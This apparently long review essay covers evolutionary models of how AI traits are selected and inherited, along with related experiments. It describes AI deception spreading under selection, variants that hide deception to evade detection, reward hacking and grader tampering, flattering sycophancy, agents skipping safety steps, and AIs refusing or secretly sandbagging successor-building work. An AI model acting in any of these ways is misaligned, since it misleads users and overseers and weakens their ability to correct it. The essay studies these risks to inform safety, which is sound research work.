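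In everyday language, a selfish agent is one that cares about itself and not about others. Hendrycks moves from the evolutionary meaning of "selfish" to this one when he introduces his conclusion. He says that the most influential AIs will be selfish, then adds, "In other words, they will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Genes for producing milk have spread widely because people want milk and breed dairy cattle, but this doesn't make a cow hostile to farmers. Boudry and Friederich make the general point that "selfish" replicators, the things that get copied, don't imply selfish individuals.

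In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved animals from the narrow, temporary goals that people give software. He also argues that a language model can only appear to deceive, because once it is in use, its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works.

This last claim is too strong. Companies use test results and customers' reactions to decide which models to develop further, so a model that misleads people successfully may well have more successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine's cheating agent got a perfect score by defeating its check, although nothing indicates that it wanted to survive. Boudry himself notes that a virus can do a lot of harm without wanting to kill anyone.

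Some of the harms Hendrycks predicts don't depend on which meaning of "selfish" he uses. Customers can become dependent on an AI, or believe its flattering mistakes, whether or not it has any motives. But his most serious predictions involve AIs that hide their plans until they are powerful enough to resist people, or persuade their overseers never to switch them off. Either would require an AI to pursue a goal over time and anticipate what people will do, and a tendency to spread doesn't provide those abilities.

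Hendrycks suggests that the most successful AIs could become selfish in both senses through what he calls fitness convergence. If AIs could rewrite their own values, some might come to value their own spread above everything else and outcompete the rest. This could happen only if people didn't reverse the change, and if valuing their own spread helped AIs spread more than being useful to people did.

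## A mathematical model of AIs that design their descendants

The machines in Ely and Szentes's market copy their own software with small errors, much as organisms copy their genes. But an AI that designs its successor could change nearly everything about it in one generation. Harris, of University College London's institute of neurology, built a model of this case in which AIs design their descendants and people decide how much computing power those descendants get. He starts with the standard mathematics of biological evolution and works out which parts still hold when changes between generations can be large.

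### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The Price equation, which Hendrycks also uses, has two terms:

change in average = selection + transmission

The selection term is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is an individual's fitness divided by the population's average. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The transmission term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

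The trait can be fitness itself. Suppose half the programs in a population have a fitness of 1 and the other half have a fitness of 3, so the average is 2. The fitter half produces three-quarters of the next generation. If offspring are just like their parents, average fitness rises to 2.5, and selection accounts for all of the increase. If the fitter programs instead design successors with a fitness of only 2, selection still adds 0.5, but the transmission term is ¾ × (2 − 3), or −0.75, so average fitness falls to 1.75.

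Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection covers the case without mutation, where the transmission term is zero. Average fitness then rises by the variance in fitness divided by the average, which is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 in the example. A variance is never negative, so average fitness keeps rising until only the fittest of the original types remain. According to *The purpose of adaptation*, the theorem gives a formal basis to the idea that selection leads organisms to behave as if maximising fitness were their purpose. Many biologists misread the theorem to mean that average fitness always increases, but George Price later showed that it describes only the part of the change that selection causes.

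The Price equation holds however drastically an AI redesigns its successor, because it follows from the definitions of its terms. For the same reason, it can't predict anything by itself. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) repeats a critic's comparison of the equation to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is useful to someone who doesn't yet know the aim of the game. The equation defines selection precisely, but a prediction also requires a theory of how offspring differ from parents.

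Biologists have a rough theory of how offspring differ in fitness from their parents, since most mutations are small and more of them reduce fitness than increase it. Nobody has a similar theory for AIs that design their descendants. The transmission term, which measures this difference, could be very large, whether positive or negative, depending on what the AI designs. Fisher's theorem doesn't help, because it requires that term to be zero.

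Even in biology, mutation can stop the fittest type from winning. Harris gives a formula for the growth of a population clustered around a fitness peak when mutation keeps pushing offspring off it. Suppose two traits vary, and one peak reaches a fitness of 3 but is only as wide as a typical mutation, while another reaches 2 but is ten times as wide. By this formula, a population grows about 1.15-fold per generation on the tall peak and 1.81-fold on the low one, because most offspring on the low peak stay on it. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

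### A tree of programs

Harris replaces random mutation with a tree of programs. The first program is at the root, and branches lead from each program to the programs it might design. The tree never ends, and no branch leads back to an earlier program. This is a simplification, but the number of programs that would fit in one terabyte of memory has more than 2.4 trillion digits, so an AI is very unlikely to arrive at the same design twice.

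Two sets of numbers determine what happens on the tree. The design probabilities, Q, give the chance that a program proposes each possible successor. The programs determine these probabilities, and Harris treats them as facts about what the code does when it runs, so the model need not assume that programs have intentions. People determine the fitness values, f, by allocating computing power. A program that often crashes before producing a successor has low fitness, and one that never produces a successor has a fitness of zero.

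A program's abundance in the next generation is its parent's abundance multiplied by the parent's fitness and by the probability that the parent designs it. For example, if there is one unit of the root program, and it has a fitness of 2 and designs program A three times out of four and program B otherwise, the next generation contains 1.5 units of A and 0.5 of B. If people then give A a fitness of 1 and B a fitness of 4, A has 1.5 units of descendants one generation later and B has 2. B's lineage has grown from 25% of the population to 57%, even though the root designs A more often.

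### Lineage exponents

How well a program does in the long run depends mostly on its descendants. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's lineage grows per generation over the very long run. If a lineage starts with one unit of the program and has size Z(s) after s generations, its exponent is the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as s increases. (Some lineages fluctuate so wildly that no such value exists, and for those Harris uses upper and lower limits.)

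Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage is three times the size of B's. But A's lineage then stops growing, while B's overtakes it in the fourth generation and is more than 700 times larger by the twentieth. A's lineage exponent is 1, and B's is 1.5.

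Growth rates multiply across generations, so a bad generation does more damage than an ordinary average suggests. A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4 quadruples every two generations, which is equivalent to doubling each generation, although the ordinary average of 1 and 4 is 2.5. Within a generation, ordinary averaging applies, so one very successful branch can make up for many failed ones.

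A program's exponent can't exceed that of any of its ancestors, because each ancestor's lineage includes the program's own. If a branch's exponent drops below the root's, its share of the population shrinks towards zero, even if the branch itself keeps growing.

In one of Harris's examples, every program has two equally likely successors, one slightly fitter and one slightly less fit, and the differences halve with each generation. The root has a fitness of 1 and a lineage exponent of 2. If the first successor is the less fit one, the exponent of that branch drops to 1, and no later improvement can raise it again. After ten generations, only one of the 1,024 possible programs still has an exponent of 2. Early design choices matter this much only because the possible improvements shrink so quickly in this tree, and real software may allow a lineage to recover much later.

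The Huxley-Gödel Machine applies a similar idea in practice by favouring agents with successful descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's developers adopted this rule because an agent's benchmark score didn't match its potential for self-improvement. But they can count only the descendants produced so far, whereas a lineage exponent depends on all future generations.

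### How fitness can fall for ever

The simplest tree is a single line, in which each program can design only one successor. Suppose the first program has a fitness of 1, the next ½, then ¼, and so on. Every generation consists entirely of the newest program, so there is no variation for selection to act on and the selection term in the Price equation is always zero. The transmission term is always negative, and average fitness falls towards zero.

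Harris admits that this seems odd, since one would expect a capable AI to design capable successors. The model doesn't assume that it will, because doing a job well enough to earn resources and designing a good successor are separate abilities. A temporary fall in fitness might also be needed to reach a much better design.

Without an archive, the Darwin Gödel Machine was a single line of descent, or close to one, and it hardly improved. In practice, a developer who saw performance collapse would go back to an earlier version, but a single line doesn't allow that.

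### Locked copies

Harris adds a condition called locking, which lets the population keep the fitness it has already reached. Every program must have at least some fixed probability, η (eta), of leaving a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only further copies of itself. A developer could roughly meet this condition by continuing to run every old model unchanged.

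If fitness also has an upper limit, locking is enough to make average fitness approach the highest value that the tree can reach. Suppose that value is 3 and η is 10%. The population can be split into two groups, with locked copies whose fitness is above 2.9 in the first and all other programs in the second. A program with a fitness of 2.9 or less has at most 2.9 offspring per generation. An unlocked program with a higher fitness has at most 3, and at least 10% of them join the first group, so it adds at most 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 offspring to the second. The second group therefore grows at most 2.9-fold per generation.

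Sooner or later the tree produces a program with a fitness above 2.9, say 2.95. The number of its locked copies grows 2.95-fold each generation, and they eventually make up almost the whole population. The same reasoning works for any threshold below 3, so average fitness must approach 3.

Harris also examines a weaker condition, under which every program has at least a probability η of designing a successor that is as fit as itself or fitter. This doesn't prevent average fitness from going up and down for ever. If η is 10%, a line that keeps a fitness of 3 may lose 90% of its offspring to worse designs in every generation, so it could shrink to 0.3 times its size each time. With locking, that loss happens only once, and the number of copies then triples every generation.

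The theorem gives no time limit. In the example, 2.95 is so close to 2.9 that the locked copies might need about 135 generations to grow tenfold relative to the rest, and the tree might take far longer to produce their ancestor. The theorem also implies that locked copies eventually make up almost all of the population, so only a shrinking share of the AIs still design anything new.

Locking also preserves programs regardless of their traits, so a program that gained its resources by misleading people leaves locked copies just as an honest one does.

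### Unlimited fitness and single disasters

The result depends on fitness having an upper limit. Without one, each new program can be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its offspring far outnumber the locked copies. Suppose that 10% of each such program's offspring are locked copies, 5% have a still fitter design, and the other 85% are failures with a fitness of zero. If fitness grows fast enough, nearly everything in each generation comes from the newest success, so about 85% of the population are failures. Average fitness is still enormous because the remaining programs are so fit. Harris doesn't know whether the average could also keep returning to low levels.

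A program can have high fitness without benefiting people. Harris allows usefulness to vary among programs of the same fitness and assumes that the total benefit is the sum of what each program contributes. If average usefulness changes smoothly with fitness and stays within limits, the expected benefit approaches the level typical of the fittest programs. This benefits people only if the fittest programs are useful. If people gave the most resources to the most addictive AIs, the population's usefulness would approach that of addictive AIs.

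Averages are also misleading when one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose selection has reduced dangerous programs to one in a million, and a million programs are running. If each is dangerous independently of the others, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 63%. Average fitness could be almost perfect while the risk of disaster stayed high. Harris uses a measure of utility that becomes infinitely negative when a program of zero fitness appears, so even a tiny chance of such a program outweighs everything else.

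### Capability and deception together

Harris's main result about misaligned AI concerns programs that can earn resources both by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate them. He defines a program's fitness as the sum of these two contributions. He also assumes that AIs inherit capability and deception independently, so a deceptive AI is no more or less likely than an honest one to design a capable successor. Neither trait limits the other, so the fittest possible program has the most of both, and the population approaches that maximum if there is locking and an upper limit on fitness.

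A small example, which isn't in Harris's paper, shows how fast this could happen. Capability contributes 1 or 2 to fitness, and deception contributes 0 or 1. The four types start with equal shares, and their descendants are identical to them.

| Type | Fitness | Start | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable, honest | 1 | 25% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| Less capable, deceptive | 2 | 25% | 10% | 2% |
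| More capable, honest | 2 | 25% | 10% | 2% |
| More capable, deceptive | 3 | 25% | 79% | 97% |
| All deceptive types | | 50% | 89% | 98% |

The more capable honest type does no better than the less capable deceptive one, because fitness gained by pretence counts as much as fitness gained by ability. The population also becomes more capable, with 98% of it having the higher capability after ten generations. People would see their AIs getting better at real tasks, but they could not tell from this whether deception was also spreading.

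If deception earned nothing from the start, the deceptive share would stay at 50%, because selection would affect only capability. If people stopped rewarding deception after ten generations, the share would stay at about 98%, because selection would no longer favour deception but wouldn't act against it either. The share would fall only if deception reduced fitness. If it lowered the capable type's fitness from 2 to 1.9, the share would take about 80 generations to fall from 98% to 50%.

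### Catching deceivers

Harris doesn't model detection, but the same example can be extended to illustrate its effect. Suppose developers catch each deceptive AI with probability p and discard it before it leaves descendants. The capable deceiver's fitness drops from 3 to 3 × (1 − p), while the capable honest type's fitness stays at 2. The honest type therefore has the higher fitness when p exceeds one third.

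Detection just above the threshold removes deceivers slowly. If the two capable types start with equal shares, deceivers make up 26% of their combined total after ten generations at p = 40%, and 5% at p = 50%. The threshold also depends on how much deception adds to an AI's apparent capability. If genuine capability contributes c and deception adds d, checks must catch more than d ÷ (c + d) of the deceivers. With c = 2, increasing d from 1 to 4 raises the threshold from one third to two thirds.

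Holding p fixed assumes that deceivers never get better at hiding. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a different evolutionary model to show that when people evaluate AIs imperfectly, strong penalties can favour AIs that evade control or only appear to comply. Penalties have to be strong enough that misbehaviour isn't advantageous, but not so strong that evasion becomes more advantageous than compliance.

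In the four-type example, suppose another variant gives up half a unit of fitness to hide its deception perfectly, leaving it with a fitness of 2.5. When developers catch no one, the ordinary deceiver is fitter, at 3. Once they catch more than one in six ordinary deceivers, the hidden variant becomes the fittest type. Stricter checks of the same kind remove only other deceivers, so the hidden variant beats the honest type however high p goes. The honest type would be fittest only if hiding reduced fitness by more than deception adds, or if developers found a way to detect the hidden variant.

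### Which assumptions matter

Harris's result holds only if deception earns resources, which Boudry denies. If Boudry is right, deception adds 0 in the four-type example, and deceivers stay at 50%. The two therefore disagree about a quantity that can be measured. Some laboratory evidence counts against Boudry, including *Evolving Deception*, a 2026 paper on agents that come to rely on deception as they evolve under competition.

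The assumption that capability and deception are inherited independently matters just as much. If an AI could be either more capable or deceptive, but not both, the fittest type in the table, the capable deceiver, could not exist. The capable honest type and the less capable deceiver would each approach half the population, and the honest type would win if it were even slightly more capable than the model assumes. Such a trade-off could arise if deceiving people took effort that an AI would otherwise spend on the task. But the skills might also overlap, since an AI that understands people well is probably better at both helping and misleading them. Deception would then increase with capability, even without a separate search for it.

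Traits can also spread because they happen to occur together with rewarded ones. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated models that each hold a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value to the world. Models with better scores leave more descendants. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well but does harm. When score and value were unrelated, deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25% at the start to about 35%. Eicher argues that low-scoring beliefs could also spread alongside similar high-scoring ones in versions where the test questions drew on clusters of similar beliefs and random changes occurred between generations. The beliefs are random numbers rather than measurements of real models, so the simulation shows how this could happen but not how often it does.

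The tree also rules out merging two designs, which would give a program more than one parent. In practice, developers combine ideas from many systems, and the Mendel Gödel Machine, built by Liu and colleagues, lets an agent learn from one in another lineage. Merging a capable honest program with a less capable deceptive one could produce the capable deceiver even if no such program existed at the start. Merging could also combine useful traits from several honest programs. A trait could then outlive the lineage in which it arose, so lineage exponents would no longer be enough to predict which traits last.

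The AIs in Harris's model don't respond to one another or to people. Each deception strategy has a fixed payoff, so an AI can't behave well until it has enough resources and then change course. People in the model also can't become more suspicious after an incident or retrain a successor before using it, although safety training can outweigh selection for deception.

Lo and Zhao's model includes some of these responses, and its results are less one-sided. Many copies of an AI can fail together because they share the same weights or infrastructure, and they may then need people to restore them. If people preferentially restore the AIs that helped them, selection can favour helpful behaviour even though it slows an AI's spread in normal times. This works only if people can accurately identify the helpful AIs and the AIs can't restore themselves. People may also stop checking the AIs, since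 even those who don't check benefit from well-behaved ones.

### Would objective tests help?

Harris provisionally concludes that people should allocate resources to AIs by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than by human judgement. If nobody's opinion affects which AIs get resources, an AI gains nothing by fooling people. He accepts that AIs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests, but thinks this wouldn't specifically favour deceiving people.

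That follows in his model, but in practice it depends on what counts as objective. Persuasion can do little to change the result of timing a program or checking a proof. A language model that grades essays is also automatic, but if it learned from human ratings, it may reward the same confident or flattering answers that people do. Replacing human judges with such a grader could do little to reduce the selection for deception.

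Reward hacking can also mislead people without selection for deception. Anyone who saw only the perfect score of the Darwin Gödel Machine's cheating agent would have believed that the agent no longer faked its tool use. A company that allocated computing power by that score would have favoured the agent for exploiting the test, and its managers would have been misled just as if the agent had lied to them.

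Reward hacking is not necessarily the milder problem. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company outside the test.

Changing the tests regularly, which might make them harder to exploit, lowered the models' true value in Eicher's simulation when it was the only change. Better detection of harmful beliefs reduced their share by about 4 percentage points, though test scores also fell. Combining both measures with random changes between generations reduced the share by about 9 points without lowering scores. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three are necessary.

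Harris's advice is most convincing for work whose results a program can check completely, such as making code run faster. Even there, a test that does not measure deception will not remove existing deceivers, as the four-type example shows. Removing them requires a separate check that penalises deception, which in turn favours any AI that can evade it.

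## Experiments on which traits are rewarded and inherited

In Harris's model, deception spreads if it earns resources and if AIs pass it on to their successors. Researchers can test both conditions on current AI models. They test the first by rewarding a model for some ordinary kind of success and checking whether it becomes less honest. They test the second by giving a model a trait, training another model on its output, and checking whether the second model also has the trait.

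### Training models to win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, election campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. Another language model then simulated 20 people with different life stories, who each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou trained the first model on the version the majority chose. A second method also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

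El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, then had GPT-4o check messages about new products, candidates and stories for false or misleading claims. The table gives results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, minus 50%.

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | False or misleading before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
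| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in every case except Llama's social media posts. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which sounds less alarming than the 188.6% increase reported in the abstract.

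False claims can't explain most of the models' success. Llama's win rate rose by about 6 percentage points after training, while the share of its pitches that were misleading rose by only about one in 300. Even if each of those extra misleading pitches won a contest that an honest pitch would have lost, they would account for about a twentieth of the gain. When El and Zou showed pairs of pitches to real people, they chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases. The persuasive skill therefore carried over to human readers, but the result doesn't show that those readers favoured false claims.

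El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric again rose, by 18% and 19% on average relative to the untrained models. Election disinformation didn't change on average. Qwen's gain in sales was far larger with this audience, at 7.8 points, but its misleading claims rose by only 6%, compared with 40% in the experiment with life stories. If misleading claims had been driving sales, one would expect the larger gain in sales to come with the larger rise in those claims.

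El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change might come from the extra training and not from the audience's choices. Training another copy on versions picked at random would separate the two effects. The experiment is fairly good evidence that training for approval can make a model less truthful, but weak evidence that audiences reward the false statements.

*Evolving Deception* provides more direct evidence on that second point. The researchers ran six language-model agents through 50 competitive scenarios and let them revise their own strategies. Agents without special guidance drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could still work. Deceptive agents won bids although their abilities hadn't improved, and the agents increasingly justified or played down what they had done.

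### An update that users liked

Real users can also reward a harmful trait. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

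OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with an update that made a model more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals determine a response's score. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

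User approval then helped the update a second time, when OpenAI was deciding whether to release it. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and the other tests looked good. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

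It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and hasn't published a test of each change alone. The release decision is clearer evidence for the selection argument, because the company chose between an old model and a new one, and the worse one scored better on a measure of approval. The quick withdrawal is evidence against the argument, but millions of users could easily notice flattery, and the same process might have missed a trait that rarely appeared.

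### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Rewarding a model for one bad behaviour may lead it to develop others. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers trained models using the kind of reinforcement learning that goes into the company's products. Models that learned to cheat on tests also began to misbehave in other ways, which the training hadn't directly rewarded.

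*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review of reward hacking cases, suggests that a model that exploits a flaw in one test may at first learn only that trick. If training keeps rewarding tricks across many tasks, the model may learn the more general strategy of working out what the evaluator can be made to reward. It can then apply that strategy to tasks where nobody has seen it cheat before.

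Anthropic reduced the spread with inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions to present the unwanted behaviour as acceptable for the task at hand. A model that earns reward by cheating then learns to cheat when the instructions allow it, instead of learning to do something it shouldn't. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the aim as tying the behaviour to a context that the model won't meet in normal use.

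*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested the technique on a smaller scale. The researchers gave two Qwen models arithmetic puzzles along with an editable file that checked the answers. During training, the instructions included a sentence hinting at this loophole, and the models exploited it nearly every time. When the researchers removed the sentence after training, the cheating almost disappeared.

But the models could still cheat, and some other phrase might prompt them to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises this concern about several common remedies, which can leave a model that misbehaves only when particular triggers are present. A developer who tested such a model without the trigger would see nothing wrong and might build the next model from it.

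### Several motives, one record

Christiano's influence-seeking policy is one case of a more general problem, which Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* described in December 2025. When a motive leads to behaviour that earns reward, training strengthens that motive. Training therefore tends to keep any motive that leads to its own selection, whether the motive is to help users, score well or gain influence later.

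Training can separate two motives only where they lead to different behaviour. If a helpful model and a score-seeking one would give the same answers to 1,000 tasks, those tasks can't favour either motive, and the one the model ends up with depends on which was easier for training to reach. Even a sound test may therefore fail to remove a score-seeking motive. A flawed test can promote it, because a score-seeking model scores higher on tasks where it can cheat without detection.

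*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* expects that a model seeking high scores would probably keep behaving much as it did in training, and would want fairly limited things. The commenter considers a misaligned schemer, which behaves well to gain power for its own ends, close to the worst case.

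The account's author acknowledges that its model of selection leaves out the possibility that an AI might change its aims by reflecting on them. The account also doesn't estimate how likely each motive is. *From personas to intentions* proposes two kinds of evidence that could help, which are measurements of a model's internal activity and experiments that put it in situations where the candidate motives would lead to different choices. Ordinary test scores provide neither. El and Zou's results don't either, since a model that invents a selling point may be trying to persuade, or may simply have picked up a style of writing that audiences prefer.

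### How traits reach the next model

A rewarded trait affects later systems only if they inherit it. Besides model-written data and model graders, the main ways they inherit traits are through old weights and code. If a developer continues training an existing model, the new version starts with everything the old one learned, including traits nobody has noticed. An older model may also write the program that filters the successor's training data or calculates its reward. A flaw in that program can shape the successor even though the code isn't in its training data.

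Engineers can search training data for objectionable text, but the best-known experiments on inheritance suggest that this may not be enough.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard procedure:

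1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers and the marks between them.
3. They train a "student", usually another copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

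A student model trained to imitate numbers produced by a teacher that prefers cats often becomes more likely to choose cats itself. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. They attribute it to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. The teacher's preference corresponds to a small change in those weights, which also slightly alters the numbers it produces. When the student learns to imitate the numbers, its weights move in a similar direction and it acquires some of the preference.

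If this explanation is right, traits should not transfer when the two models start from different weights, and Cloud and colleagues mostly saw no transfer in such cases. Later tests had similar results. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Qwen students were trained on numbers generated by an OLMo teacher that preferred dogs. They named dogs 5.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the original Qwen model. Transfer from Qwen to OLMo also failed.

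Nief and colleagues also found no transfer when they adjusted all of the student's weights. Most experiments instead use LoRA, a form of training that takes less computation, leaving the original weights alone and adding a small set of adjustable numbers. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, could also weaken the effect. One student chose wolves 50% of the time with the prompt it had trained under but 13% with an empty prompt, not far above the original model's 9%. They concluded that subliminal learning is fragile and depends on particular settings.

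That conclusion now looks too strong. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* found the effect even when training adjusted all the weights, provided the learning rate and amount of data were right. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures.

When students learned from numbers, transfer was usually much weaker between different models than between models with the same base. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students that shared their teacher's base model preferred the teacher's favourite animal more than any control student did, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students did so, and the typical increase was less than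 one point.

Tang and colleagues got more consistent results with a method in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The teacher writes no text that could be filtered. Developers increasingly train models this way, and the method works somewhat like a model grader that scores every word.

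However, these were mostly very small models with harmless preferences, and some of the strongest transfers followed long training that damaged the student's command of language. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead. A student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but a student with a different base model did not. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student was trained on sentences paraphrased by a teacher with a favourite animal. Only two of five preferences passed strongly to the student, and the researchers didn't test traits that matter for safety.

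A company that trains each model from the same base on its predecessor's output therefore runs a greater risk of passing on unwanted traits than one that starts each model from different weights. But using different weights no longer seems to guarantee that these traits won't be inherited.

### What happens over several generations

A trait that passes to one successor may fade before it reaches the tenth. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls. Each copy generated numbers to train a student, which generated numbers to train the next student, and so on for ten generations. Every student began as a fresh copy of the original model, so the preference could pass only through the numbers.

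The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers to questions about choosing an animal. The first teachers mentioned them in every answer, their students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. After the initial drop, the rate fell by about 10% per generation on average. If a population lost carriers of a trait that fast, the trait would need a fitness advantage of about 11% to avoid dying out. The comparison is loose, because Vo and colleagues measured how often each model mentioned owls, not how many models had the preference.

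The decay may also be faster or slower in other lineages. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because their output contained many usable numbers. In another lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter removed nearly all of its output, and the trait didn't survive.

The experiment also showed that behavioural tests can miss a trait if they are run under the wrong conditions. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a trace of the preference. Adding that trace to the original model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt.

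Traits often seem to fade when each generation starts afresh. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a persona or belief and repeatedly trained new ones on their predecessors' outputs. The traits mostly weakened or stayed the same, and when they did grow stronger, the models generally became less coherent. The exception was a method that trains a model to prefer some answers to others. Traits could reliably grow when the same model kept training to prefer its own outputs, but this stopped when the researchers started each cycle from the original weights.

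*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model acting as its own teacher could become less safe, even on harmless data, when teacher and student changed together. Ordinary training on 20 of the model's safe answers didn't cause this, nor did learning from a teacher with fixed weights. The two studies use different methods, but in both the problem arose when a model kept learning from its own changing behaviour. Passing on old weights may therefore be riskier than passing on data alone.

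### Agents that update themselves

An agent can also pass on traits through its scaffold, by saving notes about past tasks, writing tools for future use, or rearranging the steps it follows. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists these three routes alongside training as the main ways agents improve themselves.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harm from such updates and found several kinds. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories. Others introduced security flaws when they wrote tools or reused old ones. The problems affected agents built on leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such problems can arise even when an agent has no competitors. For example, an agent might note that skipping a confirmation step saved time on a harmless task, then skip the step when deleting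 someone's files.

A later experiment, reported in *DoppelVet* (2026), followed agents through ten rounds of self-updating. When the agents used their usual check on updates, 30.4% of the runs became less safe at some point. Two updates could look identical to that check and still lead to different behaviour later. Redwood Research describes the same difficulty for motives. The researchers then added a method that compares candidate updates with one another before the agent keeps one. With this method, only 0.4% of the runs became less safe at some point, and no run was less safe at the end. However, the researchers who measured the improvement also designed the method, and agents under competitive pressure might find ways around it.

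### Whether an AI would want a successor

All of this matters less if AIs that can build successors choose not to. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that they may have good reason to refuse. People usually assume that an AI would want to improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes this view and concludes that AIs able to improve themselves probably will.

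In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2023) replies that the AI would face the same problem as its human developers. A more capable successor might have different goals, and the older AI might be unable to control it. Changing its own weights would be no safer, because if the change altered its goals, the new version would aim to keep the new ones. Salib doubts that an AI could catch such a shift in time unless it had learned to read goals reliably from a model's internal workings.

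The subliminal learning experiments give this argument some support. A successor trained from the same base model can acquire its predecessor's traits without anyone intending it, but the copying is partial and the traits tend to fade, so an AI that cared about its goals couldn't rely on this to pass them on.

Salib's argument assumes that the AI has goals it wants to preserve, and that it recognises the danger before it becomes able to improve itself. Salib states the second condition in a Lawfare podcast, and claims only that the risk of runaway self-improvement would then be lower than people usually think. The argument also fails if the AI solves the problem of passing on its goals, or finds improvements that don't change them. For example, running the same model on more chips needn't change its goals.

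A more immediate objection is that the AI may not get to decide whether to help build its successor. As a commenter points out in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier*, developers will have AIs do this work as soon as they can, and to some extent they already do. To avoid it, an AI would have to refuse openly or secretly do the work badly. If it refused, its developers could give the job to a model that would do it. In Harris's terms, an AI that never produces a successor has a fitness of zero, so selection would remove the caution that Salib describes.

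### Selection and inheritance together

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that combined selection and inheritance. Twenty agents worked on arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

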